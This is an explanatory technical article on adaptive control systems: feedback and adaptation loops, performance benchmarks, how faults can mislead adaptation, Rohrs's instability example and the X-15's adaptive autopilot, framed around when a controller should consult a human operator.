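# Control systems that revise their own algorithms, and when they should consult a human operator

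## Control loops and the parts of them that can change

A control system steers a physical process towards a target by measuring the process and acting on the result. Thermostats, cruise control and aircraft autopilots are examples. Most control systems follow a rule that an engineer chose in advance. Adaptive controllers, which date from the 1950s, also adjust numbers in the rule while the process runs, and AI agents have begun to write new rules. Each of these steps shifts some decisions from the engineer to the machine, which raises the question of when the machine should consult its operator, the human who supervises it and can instruct, correct or stop it.

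### The feedback loop

In the terms Boyd uses in *Feedback control systems*, the plant is the thing to be controlled. A sensor measures a quantity, a controller computes a response, and an actuator, such as a heater or a motor, carries it out. The rule the controller uses to compute its response is the control algorithm. Anything else that affects the plant, such as a gust of wind or a change in the raw material, is a disturbance. The parts form a loop because the controller's action changes the plant, which affects the next measurement and therefore the controller's next action.

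James Watt's steam engine of the late 1780s had a mechanical control loop. Two heavy balls spun with the engine's shaft. When the engine ran too fast, they swung outwards and pulled a lever that closed the steam valve, and when it ran too slowly, they dropped and opened the valve.

For a case simple enough to calculate, take a tank of water with an electric heater. Its temperature obeys

dy/dt = −ay + bu

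where y is the temperature in degrees above the surrounding air, u is the command to the heater, a is the rate at which heat leaks out and b is the strength of the heater. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, a set of lecture slides from Lund University, work through this equation with a = 1 and b = 0.5, though without attaching it to a tank. Measure time in hours. With the heater off, a tank at 30 degrees cools to about 11 in the first hour. A steady command of 60 holds it at 30, because the heating (0.5 × 60) then exactly matches the loss (1 × 30).

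Setting the command to 60 and leaving it there is open-loop control, in which the actions ignore what the plant is doing. It works until something changes. If someone leaves the lid off, for example, a rises to 1.5 and the same command holds the tank at only 20 degrees.

A feedback rule uses the thermometer. Write r for the target temperature and let the controller compute

u = 4r − 2y

Substituting this rule into the tank's equation gives dy/dt = −2y + 2r, so the temperature settles at the target twice as fast as it would without feedback. With the lid off, the tank settles at 24 degrees, compared with 20 without feedback. The error falls from 10 degrees to 6, even though the rule has no term for the lid.

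Making the rule react more strongly helps reduce the error. In Boyd's example of a heated plate, a 5 °F drop in the room's temperature leaves the plate 5 °F too cold without feedback and about 0.45 °F too cold with a strong feedback term. But feedback also passes the sensor's errors into the plant, and *Historical Introduction*, the opening chapter of a control textbook, adds that feedback can make a stable system unstable. The same chapter says that every controller design implies a model of the plant, whether or not the designer wrote one down. For example, the numbers 4 and 2 in the tank's rule are good choices only if a is 1 and b is 0.5.

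### A second loop around the first

If the controller multiplies y by 1 instead of 2 while the lid is off, the equation becomes dy/dt = −2y + 2r again, and the tank returns to 30 degrees and responds as fast as it did before. An adaptive controller makes this kind of correction itself.

Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Control*, define an adaptive control system as one that measures a performance index and acts to keep it within an acceptable range. The index is a number that measures how well the control loop is working, and the system computes it from the signals in the loop. An adaptation mechanism compares the index with values the designer has marked as acceptable, then changes the controller's parameters or adds an extra control signal. This creates a second feedback loop, which controls the performance index. The first two columns below follow their comparison of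 the loops, and the last applies it to the tank.

| Feedback loop | Adaptation loop | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled variable | Performance index | The gap that remains once the temperature settles |
| Sensor | Measurement of the index | A program that averages the gap over several hours |
| Target | Desired index | A gap of less than 1 degree |
| Disturbance | Change in the plant's own parameters | The open lid, which raises a from 1 to 1.5 |
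| Controller | Adaptation mechanism | A program that changes the multiplier of y from 2 to 1 |

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two ways the mechanism can find the new number. Direct adaptive control updates the controller's parameters directly from the observed behaviour, often by comparing the plant with a reference model, which simulates how the plant should respond. Indirect adaptive control first estimates the plant's parameters and then redesigns the controller around them. On the tank, the indirect method would estimate a and b from recent data and set the multiplier of y to (2 − a)/b, which is 2 with the lid on and 1 with it off.

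A phosphate dryer at a factory in Morocco, described by Landau and colleagues, shows why adaptive control can be worth the trouble. The raw material arrived with 7 to 20 per cent moisture and had to be dried to about 1.5 per cent, while the feed rate varied from 100 to 240 tonnes an hour. Direct adaptive control of the fuel flow regulated the dryer markedly better than a standard fixed controller and used less fuel on average.

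Feedback is the first level of this design and adaptation is the second. In practice there is often a third, the monitoring level, which checks whether the conditions for sound adaptation hold. The tank example shows why this level is needed. Suppose the water has stayed at 30 degrees all night under a command of 60. Those readings fit a = 1 and b = 0.5, but they fit a = 2 and b = 1 equally well, along with every other pair in which a is twice b. The correct multiplier of y is 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The readings can't determine which pair is correct, and if the estimator keeps running, its estimates may drift among the pairs that fit. The monitoring level should freeze adaptation until the signals become informative again.

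It also restarts the adjustment at full strength after an abrupt change in the plant, and it rejects estimated models that can't yield a sensible controller (an estimate of b = 0 would make the tank's formula divide by zero). Landau and colleagues' remedies are all automatic and don't involve asking a person: freeze, reset, leave the controller alone, or inject a test signal to get better data.

Robust control and gain scheduling also cope with plants that vary, but neither is adaptive by this definition because neither measures the performance index and corrects it. Robust control uses one fixed design that works acceptably for a range of plants. Gain scheduling looks up the controller's parameters in a stored table using outside measurements, as commercial jet autopilots do with speed and altitude.

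The choice between robust and adaptive control depends partly on timing. *Handling Control System Uncertainty* (2026) explains that a robust controller has to work under the largest uncertainty its designer expects, while an adaptive one is meant to reduce the uncertainty by estimating as it runs, which takes time. In a simulation by Landau and colleagues, the natural frequency of an oscillating plant fell from 1 to 0.6 radians per second mid-run. An ordinary fixed controller then performed badly. A robust one was slightly slower from the start, but its performance stayed acceptable with no period of relearning. Adaptation restored the original performance, but only after a rough transition, and it left a small oscillation because the estimated model was simpler than the real plant. Adding the same adaptation to the robust controller removed that oscillation and softened the transition. Landau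 and colleagues recommend doing the robust design first and then adding adaptation.

Gain scheduling has a different weakness. Nobody checks the result, so the table gives the controller the wrong settings if the relation it records changes. The method works well where the relation is dependable. For example, a steel-galvanising line at Florange in France used stored controllers for nine combinations of strip speed and nozzle distance to cut its average zinc use by 3 per cent.

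The idea of the second loop came out of aviation. High-performance aircraft fly at such a wide range of speeds and altitudes that a controller with constant parameters would confine them to a small part of it. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) reports that Drenick and Shahbender borrowed the word "adaptation" from biology in 1957 to describe a control system that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues at MIT added an outer loop that adjusted an ordinary inner one, and Kalman proposed the indirect scheme. Slides from Lund University record flight tests on the X-15 rocket plane and the F-101A fighter in the summer of 1961. The early results were exciting, although some of the flight tests ended in disaster. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard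 and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as seeming to behave "intelligently" (quotation marks in the original).

### Four things a system might change

Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own workings. These changes differ greatly in depth, and the tank example can illustrate four kinds.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside an algorithm or a model. Reducing the multiplier of y from 2 to 1 and revising the estimate of a from 1 to 1.5 are both parameter changes.

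The control algorithm is the rule itself. A system would change it by replacing u = 4r − 2y with a rule of another form, such as one that adds a term for the gap accumulated over time. Nicholas Minorsky analysed such terms in 1922, and they are now standard. As long as the loop stays stable, the new term drives the lasting gap to zero without anyone estimating a. The distinction between algorithm and parameter depends partly on what the designer made adjustable. If the original rule had already contained the extra term, multiplied by zero, switching it on would count as a change of parameter.

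An algorithm's theoretical basis consists of the model of the plant, the structural assumptions, and the reasoning that leads from them to the rule. Structural assumptions are the ones the design never adjusts. The tank's equation assumes that a larger command means more heat, that all the water has the same temperature, and that the heater acts at once. If the heating element is a heavy block that takes twenty minutes to warm up, no values of a and b will make the equation right. The model needs a second equation for the temperature of the block, and somebody, or something, has to notice that it is missing. An algorithm can also change without a change to its theoretical basis, since Minorsky's term works with the original equation.

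The last part that can change is the goal, which includes both the target temperature and the standard of good performance. An operator who lowers the target from 30 to 25 is giving an ordinary instruction, but the program would be modifying itself if it replaced "stay within 1 degree" with "use as little electricity as possible". The goal needs separate treatment because an adaptation loop that could relax its own standard could meet it without improving anything. If it changed the standard from 1 degree to 7, it would succeed even with the lid off and the water 6 degrees too cold.

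Antsaklis (1995), in *Intelligent Learning Control*, made a similar division, listing the plant, the environment, the controller, and new design goals and constraints as things a control system might learn about. He also noted that ordinary adaptive control retains little of what it learns. If the same change occurs twice, the controller has to work out the same correction again because it stored nothing the first time.

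Of the four parts, ordinary adaptive control is designed to change only the parameters. Landau and colleagues state as its fundamental hypothesis that, for every possible set of plant parameters, a controller of the same fixed structure can meet the specification with the right parameter values. Annaswamy and Fradkov write that the field treats the form of the plant model as known and only its parameters as unknown. *Generalist AI Control* (2026) points out that these controllers need a redesign for a plant of a different form. Leite, Škrjanc and Gomide (2025), in *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control*, still consider adjusting structure and parameters together an open challenge.

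Some systems go further, such as the controllers Leite and colleagues work on, which consist of if–then rules and add new rules as data arrive. In *Self-Evolving Scientific Agent Designs Physically Reasoned White-Box Fluid Control* (2026), AI agents rewrite the source code of a controller for a jointed body in simulated fluid. They use records of earlier runs and a library of physical concepts to change the controller's logic as well as its numbers. The agents cannot alter the evaluator that scores every version, so they can revise the algorithm but not the goal.

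Even modest self-modification can succeed by its own measure and still miss something. In the example of the tank with its lid off, the adapted controller holds the water at exactly 30 degrees, the performance index is as good as it can be, and the monitoring level detects no problem. But the heater command has risen from 60 to 90. An operator walking past would see the missing lid and put it back on. The controller can't identify the cause, because the loop registers only a larger value of a, which worn insulation would have produced just as well.

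How could a system tell from its own measurements whether its algorithm is good? If it replaced the algorithm, or the theory behind it, what would justify trusting the replacement? And could it detect when a person nearby has information it lacks, and ask for it?

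## Judging a controller against an ideal

A system that judges its own algorithm needs a standard to compare its performance with. Control engineers have used four kinds: a simulation of the response they want, the best result any controller could achieve, a record of behaviour they found acceptable, and an expert program that works under ideal conditions. All four can reveal a shortfall, but the algorithm isn't always the cause.

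### A simulation of the desired response

A reference model runs alongside the plant and receives the same target. For the heated tank, let m be the simulated temperature, and let it obey

dm/dt = −2m + 2r

This is how the tank behaved under its original rule with the lid on. Now write the rule with adjustable gains, u = k₁r − k₂y. Substituting it into the tank's equation gives

dy/dt = −(a + bk₂)y + bk₁r

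The tank matches the reference when a + bk₂ = 2 and bk₁ = 2. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, that means k₁ = 4 and k₂ = 2, the numbers in the original rule. If limescale then builds up on the heating element and halves b to 0.25, the gains need to be k₁ = 8 and k₂ = 4. With the old gains and a target of 30 degrees, the water settles at 20 degrees while the simulation settles at 30.

The difference between the two outputs, e = y − m, is now −10. Landau and colleagues treat this difference as a measure of how far the real performance is from the desired one. Model reference adaptive control, a direct method, uses it to correct the gains. Whitaker's 1958 scheme for doing so became known as the MIT rule. It changes each gain θ at the rate

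dθ/dt = −γe(∂e/∂θ)

where γ sets the speed of adjustment and ∂e/∂θ is the amount by which e would change if the gain rose slightly. The rule moves each gain in the direction that shrinks e². Raising k₁ makes the water warmer, so the derivative for k₁ is positive, and since e is negative the rule raises k₁.

Engineers soon realised that the rule could make a loop unstable. Annaswamy and Fradkov write that the danger is greatest with a long enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the gains. The rule then makes a second correction before the first has taken effect, and overshoots.

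In the 1960s several researchers replaced the MIT rule with laws that they derived from a proof of stability. They used a method due to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov: find a quantity that behaves like stored energy, then choose the adjustment so that this quantity can never increase. For the tank, a suitable quantity is

V = ½e² + (b/2γ)[(k₁ − k₁*)² + (k₂ − k₂*)²]

where k₁* and k₂* are the right gains, here 8 and 4. Let the gains change according to

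dk₁/dt = −γer and dk₂/dt = γey

When you differentiate V, the terms involving the unknown correct gains cancel, leaving dV/dt = −2e². V falls whenever there is a gap, so the gap must shrink to zero, and the designer never needs to know the numbers 8 and 4. The proof assumes that b is positive, which would be false if the actuator were reversed. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that, in hindsight, the MIT rule accounted for only the first term of V.

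The proof guarantees that the gap will vanish, but not that the gains will reach their right values. If the target stays at 30 and the gains adjust slowly from 4 and 2, they settle at about 5.1 and 1.1, because the water is then at exactly 30, e is zero and the adjustment stops. With these gains, the tank approaches a new target at a rate of about 1.3 per hour, while the reference model does so at 2, so a gap will open as soon as the operator changes the setting. A perfect match with the reference model is therefore evidence only about the conditions the plant has operated under so far.

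Some reference models are also impossible to match. Landau and colleagues call the conditions for a matching controller restrictive. The usual design requires the plant model to have stable zeros, which excludes plants whose output first moves the wrong way. For example, when cold water enters a boiler, the water level can drop before it rises. No controller can make that level follow a reference that rises from the start, unless its commands can grow without limit.

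### The best any controller could do

An engineer can avoid choosing an unreachable response by calculating what is reachable. Thomas Harris, a Canadian chemical engineer, published a way to do this in 1989. A later review by Harris and Seppala, *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*, sets out the mathematics.

The method starts from the loop's dead time, the delay between an action and its first visible effect. Suppose the thermometer sits some way down a pipe, so that a change in the heater shows up two readings later. Random shocks, such as bursts of colder water, keep pushing the temperature away from its target. The deviation at reading t is the sum of what remains of all the shocks so far:

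yₜ = sₜ + 0.8sₜ₋₁ + c₂sₜ₋₂ + c₃sₜ₋₃ + …

The controller can't change the first two terms. By the time its response to a shock reaches the thermometer, the shock has already affected two readings. The later coefficients, c₂ onwards, depend on the controller, and an ideal controller would make them all zero. If the shocks are independent with a variance of 1, the smallest possible variance of the temperature is 1² + 0.8² = 1.64.

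If the observed variance is 4.1, the ratio is 1.64/4.1 = 0.4. This means 40 per cent of the variance was unavoidable, and better control could in principle have removed the other 60 per cent. Harris and Seppala use the removable share as their index, so 0 is the best score and this loop gets 0.6.

The calculation needs no model of the plant and no experiment. The first two coefficients don't depend on which controller is running, so a program can estimate them from ordinary operating records and the dead time. This matters in a factory with thousands of loops. Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, put the engineering cost of a model at 250 to 1,000 dollars per loop, and estimated that far fewer than 1 per cent of processes under ordinary controllers had one.

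Desborough and Miller, of the automation company Honeywell, also reported a survey of 26,000 industrial controllers from around 2000. All were PID controllers, the standard industrial type, which respond to the present gap, the accumulated gap and the gap's rate of change. A program graded them by combining the minimum-variance benchmark with a test for oscillation, and Honeywell adjusted the grades to what was practical for each type of measurement. It rated 16 per cent as excellent, 16 per cent as acceptable, 22 per cent as fair and 10 per cent as poor. The other 36 per cent were effectively open loop, meaning they spent more than 30 per cent of the record in manual mode or stuck at a limit. Some of those were working as intended, such as those for valves used only during start-up, but many were obsolete or had problems that kept operators from switching them to automatic.

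Minimum variance is a severe standard for a single controller. Achieving it can require violent valve movements, and the standard ignores the actuator's limits and the form of the existing controller. Dumont, Kammer and colleagues (2002), in *Control System Performance Monitoring*, consider the comparison too pessimistic in general. Huang, in *Multivariate Statistical Methods For Control Loop Performance Assessment*, warns that a controller that scores badly against this benchmark "is not necessarily a poor controller".

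One remedy is to use a benchmark that lets the effect of a shock fade gradually after the dead time. If the effect halves at each reading, the coefficients after 0.8 become 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on. Their squares add about 0.21 to the benchmark, which rises to 1.85, and the tank's score improves from 0.6 to about 0.55. But the fade rate is a choice, and another engineer might allow a slower fade and give the same loop a better score.

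A loop can also reach the minimum variance and still not be good enough. If a customer needs a variance below 1.5, a controller that achieves the minimum of 1.64 gets a perfect score but doesn't meet the requirement. Harris and Seppala attribute this kind of failure to an incapable process rather than to the control system. Retuning the controller wouldn't help, but moving the thermometer closer to the heater might cut the dead time to one reading, which would lower the minimum to 1.

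### A record of acceptable behaviour

The plant's past performance is a standard it can certainly meet, because it has done so before. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a detailed simulation of a district-heating network, in which one station sends hot water to five consumers. The controller uses model predictive control. Every five minutes, it predicts the next six hours with a neural network, calculates the cheapest series of supply temperatures that keeps the heating network within its limits, and applies the first of them.

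A monitoring program summarises each 12-hour window in eight numbers: the mean and variance of the system's efficiency, of the cost of generating heat, of the violations of limits, and of total demand. It then compares them with the same eight numbers from 35 days on which the controller worked acceptably. The comparison uses the Mahalanobis distance,

T² = (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)

where z holds the eight new numbers, μ holds their averages over the 35 days, and Σ records how they vary together.

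The matrix Σ matters because a value can be normal in one situation and alarming in another. Suppose T² is calculated from just two of the numbers, cost and demand, and their correlation is 0.9. When both are two standard deviations above average, T² is about 4, since high demand normally brings high costs. When cost is two standard deviations above average and demand is two below, T² is 80. Checking each number separately would give the same result in both cases.

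Mallick and colleagues set the threshold for all eight numbers at 15.51. If the numbers followed a multivariate normal distribution, 95 per cent of acceptable windows would fall below this threshold. The numbers don't follow that distribution exactly, so the researchers treat the threshold as an informed rule of thumb.

In the simulations, the system responds in two stages after the distance has stayed above the threshold for three days. First, a reinforcement-learning method called Q-learning adjusts extra terms in the controller's cost function and its safety margins, but leaves the neural network unchanged. If the distance stops falling but is still too large, the system refits the neural network to new data and resets the extra terms to zero. Refitting is more dependable, but it comes second because collecting informative data can disturb the heating or even require a temporary disconnection.

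The simulations covered three changes:

| Change | What restored acceptable behaviour |
|---|---|
| The station supplies water 1 °C colder than the controller requests | Retuning |
| Demand moves slightly outside the range of the neural network's training data | Retuning |
| Demand moves far outside that range | Refitting the neural network, after retuning had failed |

In the first two cases, the distance was consistently below the threshold again after eight days. So the system detected real degradation and, in simulation, corrected it each time, using the milder remedy when that was enough.

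The published procedure never calls a human. In the colder-water case, Q-learning made the controller more cautious about the temperature limits, which brought the eight numbers back to normal, but the station still supplied water a degree colder than requested. Mallick and colleagues mention unmodelled losses as a possible cause, and an engineer told about the offset could have looked for them. As with the tank's missing lid, successful adaptation removed the symptom that might have prompted someone to investigate.

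The distance measures how unusual the behaviour is, not how bad it is. A cost four standard deviations below average adds as much to T² as a cost four above, so a sudden large saving could trigger the adaptation. A record cold spell could also trigger it, even if the controller handled the cold perfectly, because demand is one of the eight numbers. But if the controller wasted fuel throughout the 35 days, the monitor won't flag the same waste later. Someone had to judge that those 35 days were acceptable, and the software applies that judgement to new data.

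### An idealised expert

Past records are of little use in a collapsed building that no robot has entered before. For such cases, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, compared a robot's progress with that of an expert program. The robot can drive itself to a point on the map, or a distant operator can drive it with a joypad. The expert program is a route planner that uses an idealised view of the surroundings, without obstacles or sensor noise, to continually compute how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal.

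The gap between that speed and the actual one, eₜ, jumps about from moment to moment, so the software smooths it:

Eₜ = 0.06eₜ + 0.94Eₜ₋₁

When E reaches about 0.07 metres per second, the software switches modes, transferring control from the operator to the robot or from the robot to the operator. The largest gap the software registers is 0.1 metres per second. If a stationary robot produced that gap continuously, E would pass 0.07 after 20 updates, but a brief pause would have little effect. The software doesn't switch while the robot is reversing, on the assumption that whoever is driving is trying to back out of trouble.

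The planner supplies the ideal speed, and Chiou and colleagues based the tolerance on operators' behavior. They replayed recordings of an earlier experiment in which operators had decided for themselves when to switch, and chose the smoothing factor and threshold that best reproduced the operators' switching times.

Sixteen people tested the system with a simulated robot. In one part of the course, artificial noise disrupted the robot's laser scanner. In another, the operator had to stop and compare pictures of rotated objects. The table gives the average results for three arrangements.

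| | Only the operator can switch | Only the software can switch | Either can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the course | 418.5 s | 392.3 s | 374.2 s |
| Time for the picture task | 40.0 s | 33.2 s | 34.5 s |
| Workload score | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Switches per run | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

The number of collisions didn't differ significantly. When either the operator or the software could switch, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, yet the runs were about 44 seconds faster than when the operator decided alone. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that some of that improvement may be due to practice, since the operator-only results came from the same people on the same course seven months earlier. In a second experiment, with a real robot in a university building, the software needed to take better account of context and sometimes competed with the operator for control.

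The switching rule assumes that whoever receives control can do better. A large gap is evidence that the current driver is making slow progress, but it doesn't show whether the other would do better. Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021) report in *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control* that when the scanner noise and the picture task overlapped, the software took control from the struggling robot and gave it to an operator who was busy with the pictures. Some operators said this was frustrating. Petousakis and colleagues then built a version that used a webcam to estimate whether the operator was facing the screen, and kept the robot in control if not. In a trial with eight people, the new version showed no statistically significant improvement, with an average completion time of 243.5 seconds, compared with 242 for the old version.

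They also describe the planner as an upper bound on performance. If rubble that isn't on the map blocks a corridor, the planner will still calculate that the robot can drive through the corridor at normal speed. The resulting gap between planned and actual performance is nobody's fault, and changing drivers won't remove its cause.

Unlike the heating controller, this system involves a human operator, but it gives the operator little information. At each switch, it sounds an alarm, announces the new mode in a synthetic voice, and displays a notice on the screen. These signals show who is now driving, but the operator has to work out why the switch happened.

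### What a shortfall can mean

A persistent shortfall does not by itself show that the algorithm is inappropriate. Suppose the tank is running the original rule, u = 4r − 2y, with a target of 30, and the thermometer reads 20. The heater command is then 80. At least four different faults would produce exactly this reading and this command.

| Fault | Actual water temperature | What happens if the system adapts its gains to close the gap |
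|---|---|---|
| Limescale has halved the strength of the heater | 20 | The water reaches 30 |
| Limescale has halved the strength of the heater, and 80 is the highest command it accepts | 20 | The water stays at 20 while the gains keep changing |
| Someone has left a cooling coil on, which removes 20 degrees' worth of heat an hour | 20 | The water reaches 30, with the heater working against the coil |
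| The thermometer reads 20 degrees too low | 40 | The reading reaches 30 and the water reaches 50 |

New gains are the right response only to the first fault. With the faulty thermometer they do harm, because they make the measured performance perfect while making the water 10 degrees hotter.

Industrial experience supports this. Desborough and Miller attribute about a third of the "fair" and "poor" ratings in their survey to control valves, which can stick and then jump. In interviews at eight sites, managers, engineers and technicians reported that tuning solved only a small proportion of problems. In one of their cases, an environmental team looking for gas leaks found a leaking valve and tightened the packing around its stem. Weeks later an operator complained that the loop had become sluggish, and the control engineer had a technician loosen the packing again. The algorithm was the same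 throughout, and the information that explained the problem was in another department.

Even a direct test of the suspected part can mislead. At a refinery in Durban, tests showed that the valves in seven badly performing loops all exceeded a standard limit for sticking and slack. But repairs later showed that the valve was limiting performance in only three. The other four needed retuning, so controller settings were the problem more often here than the interviews would suggest. A human expert who had looked only at graphs of normal operation had diagnosed all seven correctly. Seven loops are a small sample, and Desborough and Miller caution that such diagnoses depend on the expert's experience and biases.

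Errors can also enter the data after the sensor. Dumont and colleagues compared a loop's raw data with the version that a plant's archiving software had compressed to save space. The two graphs looked much the same, but the variance of the control error was 32.15 in the raw data and 53.85 in the compressed data. A program that judged the loop from the archive would have overestimated this variance by two-thirds.

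Minimum variance is the wrong ideal for some loops. A surge vessel, for example, is a tank that absorbs fluctuations in flow so that the equipment downstream receives a steady supply. Its level is supposed to rise and fall. A controller that held the level constant would score well against minimum variance but would pass every fluctuation on. Desborough and Miller estimate that about two-thirds of level controllers have this smoothing purpose, and say that engineers often fail to recognise it and tune them too tightly. The measurements don't show whether the designers meant a controller to smooth the flow or hold the level steady.

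Further tests can narrow down the causes. Dumont and colleagues describe one that checks whether the model inside a predictive controller is still valid. It compares the model's errors under automatic control with the plant's output under manual control. If the model is right, the two records should have the same statistical properties, however noisy the plant is. They tried the test on an industrial lime kiln and found too little evidence to reject the model, which they attribute mainly to the controller's very cautious tuning. More aggressive control would expose the errors of a simple model more often.

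But some causes remain inseparable however long the system experiments. Take the last two faults in the table, and let x be the thermometer's reading. Once either fault is in place, the reading obeys

dx/dt = −x + 0.5u − 20

The equation is the same for the cooling coil and the bad thermometer, so any sequence of heater commands would produce the same readings in both cases. Neither a test signal nor a better algorithm working from the same data can distinguish them. The distinction matters because one fault calls for more heat and the other for less. An operator could identify the fault by dipping a second thermometer in the water.

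## When the assumptions behind a controller are false

New gains were the right response to only one of the four faults on the tank, but adaptation responds to every gap as if the gains were wrong. The designer's assumptions about the plant can also be wrong, and adaptation can then make a working loop unstable.

### What adaptive control takes for granted

The fundamental hypothesis of adaptive control is that a controller of fixed structure always has a setting that works, and the adaptation loop only has to find it. Landau and colleagues conclude that an adaptive controller can't be treated as a "black box" for controlling an unknown plant, because the designer must know enough in advance to choose the controller's structure, the design method and a level of performance that the plant can reach.

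The standard stability proofs for model reference adaptive control date from around 1980. They make four assumptions about the plant:

- **Direction.** The designer knows which way the actuator pushes. On the tank, this means knowing that b is positive.
- **Complexity.** The designer knows an upper limit on how many quantities describe the plant's state. The tank's equation has one, the water temperature. A heavy heating block would add a second.
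- **Directness.** The designer knows how many stages lie between the command and the measurement. In the tank's equation the command sets the rate of warming directly. With a heavy block, the command warms the block and the block then warms the water.
- **Stable zeros.** This excludes plants such as the boiler whose water level drops before it rises.

In their simplest form, the proofs also assume that the actuator carries out every command in full and that the sensor has no errors.

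### A reversed actuator

An ordinary heater can't cool water, so suppose the tank has a thermoelectric element instead, which heats when current flows one way and cools when it flows the other. An electrician connects the two wires the wrong way round. The element is as strong as before, but b is now −0.5.

The fundamental hypothesis still holds when b is negative, because a good setting exists. The gains k₁ = −4 and k₂ = −2 match the reference model. The problem is in how the controller searches for them.

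Start with the water at 30 degrees, a target of 30 and the old gains of 4 and 2. The tank's equation gives

dy/dt = −30 − 0.5(4 × 30 − 2 × 30) = −60

so the water begins to cool at 60 degrees an hour. The simulated temperature stays at 30, the gap e becomes negative, and the adaptation laws start to change both gains. Their combined effect on the command is

r(dk₁/dt) − y(dk₂/dt) = −γe(r² + y²)

The bracket can't be negative, so adaptation raises the command whenever the water is too cold. That would be right if the wiring were correct, but here it cools the water further, which widens the gap and speeds up the adaptation.

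The proof from the previous section breaks in an instructive place. Write D for the squared distance between the gains and their right values, so that the energy-like quantity is

V = ½e² + (b/2γ)D

The derivation of dV/dt = −2e² does not depend on the sign of b, so V still falls. But the proof of success also requires V to have a lower bound, and when b is negative the second term can decrease without limit. At the start, D is 8² + 4² = 80 and e is zero, so V is −20/γ. V cannot rise above this value, so D is always at least 80 + 2γe². This means the gains can never be closer to their right values than they were at the start.

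Reversing the sign of both adaptation laws cures the problem, provided that the designer knows about the wires. (Roger Nussbaum later found a rule that works without knowing the direction.)

Aerodynamics can cause a reversal, as bad wiring can. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) describes an example. When a pilot commands a roll, the control surfaces may also swing the nose sideways. The air then strikes the aircraft at an angle and produces another rolling force. If this force opposes and exceeds the one from the control surfaces, the aircraft rolls the wrong way. The effect depends on speed and angle of attack, so an actuator can have the right sign in one part of a flight and the wrong sign in another.

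### A fast stage that the model left out

The sign of b was simply wrong in the tank's case. In 1982 Charles Rohrs and three colleagues at MIT showed that a model can be nearly right and still lead adaptation to instability. Their example resembles the tank, with time in seconds. The designer believes that the plant obeys

dy/dt = −y + 2u

and wants it to follow the reference model dm/dt = −3m + 3r. The rule is again u = k₁r − k₂y, and the right gains are 1.5 and 1. In the real plant, however, the command first passes through a fast stage, which turns u into v:

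d²v/dt² + 30(dv/dt) + 229v = 229u

and it is v that drives y. After a step in the command, v settles at u within about a third of a second, while y takes several seconds to respond fully. An engineer who tested the plant with steps would have little reason to suspect the extra stage.

The loop is stable for every positive value of k₂ in the designer's model, but in the real plant it becomes unstable when k₂ exceeds about 17 and oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, or roughly two and a half cycles per second. At this frequency the output lags half a cycle behind the command, so it falls as the command rises, and the actuator is in effect reversed.

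Rohrs and his colleagues used that frequency in the target:

r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t

The adaptation law responded to the oscillating part as it does on the miswired tank. The gains grew until the loop went unstable.

They also found that the system can become unstable more slowly, with only a constant target and a small oscillation in the measured output. With a constant target, k₁ stops drifting once the gap e averages zero. But k₂ changes at the rate γey, and both e and y contain the oscillation. Their product contains the square of the oscillation, which is never negative, so k₂ keeps rising. If the output oscillates by 0.5 in each direction, the square averages 0.125, so with γ = 1, k₂ rises by roughly that amount every second. It passes its correct value of 1 and continues towards 17, even though the average output remains correct.

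Engineers have several ways to protect an adaptive controller when its assumptions are false. A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is smaller than the expected noise. Leakage pulls the gains gently back towards a starting value. Normalisation scales down large signals so that they can't cause violent changes, and filters remove fast signals before they reach the adaptation law. Each method has a drawback. For example, a dead zone leaves small errors uncorrected, and the designer has to know how large the noise will be.

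Projection confines each gain to a range chosen in advance. In the version that Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, analyse, a gain θ moves freely up to an inner limit θ₁. Between there and an outer limit θ₂, the law multiplies any outward movement by

(θ₂² − θ²)/(θ₂² − θ₁²)

which falls from 1 at the inner limit to 0 at the outer one. They prove that all the signals in the loop then stay bounded, for any bounded target and for a class of omitted dynamics that includes Rohrs's. Many earlier replies had guaranteed this only near a good starting point, or only if the target varied enough to keep the data informative.

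A bounded error can still be large. The theorem also holds only if the designer knows how far the plant's unknown parameter can vary, and if the loop is stable with the gain held at its outer limit. On Rohrs's plant, a limit of 5 on k₂ would leave ample room for the right value of 1 and stay well below 17, where the loop becomes unstable. But a designer who didn't know about the fast stage couldn't have calculated that threshold and would have had to choose the limit out of general caution.

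### The loss of X-15-3

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at 45,000 feet. On high flights it climbed to where the air was too thin for its tail surfaces to steer it, so the pilot controlled its attitude with small rocket jets. Two of the three aircraft had damping systems with gains that the pilot selected. The third, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

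NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the adaptive controller worked. A simple reference model turned the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation, and the controller multiplied the difference between the desired and actual rates by a gain. It raised this gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability, then kept the oscillation below a preset size. The high gain made the aircraft follow the reference model closely. The method needed no table of gains or measurements of speed or air pressure. Pilots preferred X-15-3 to the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere.

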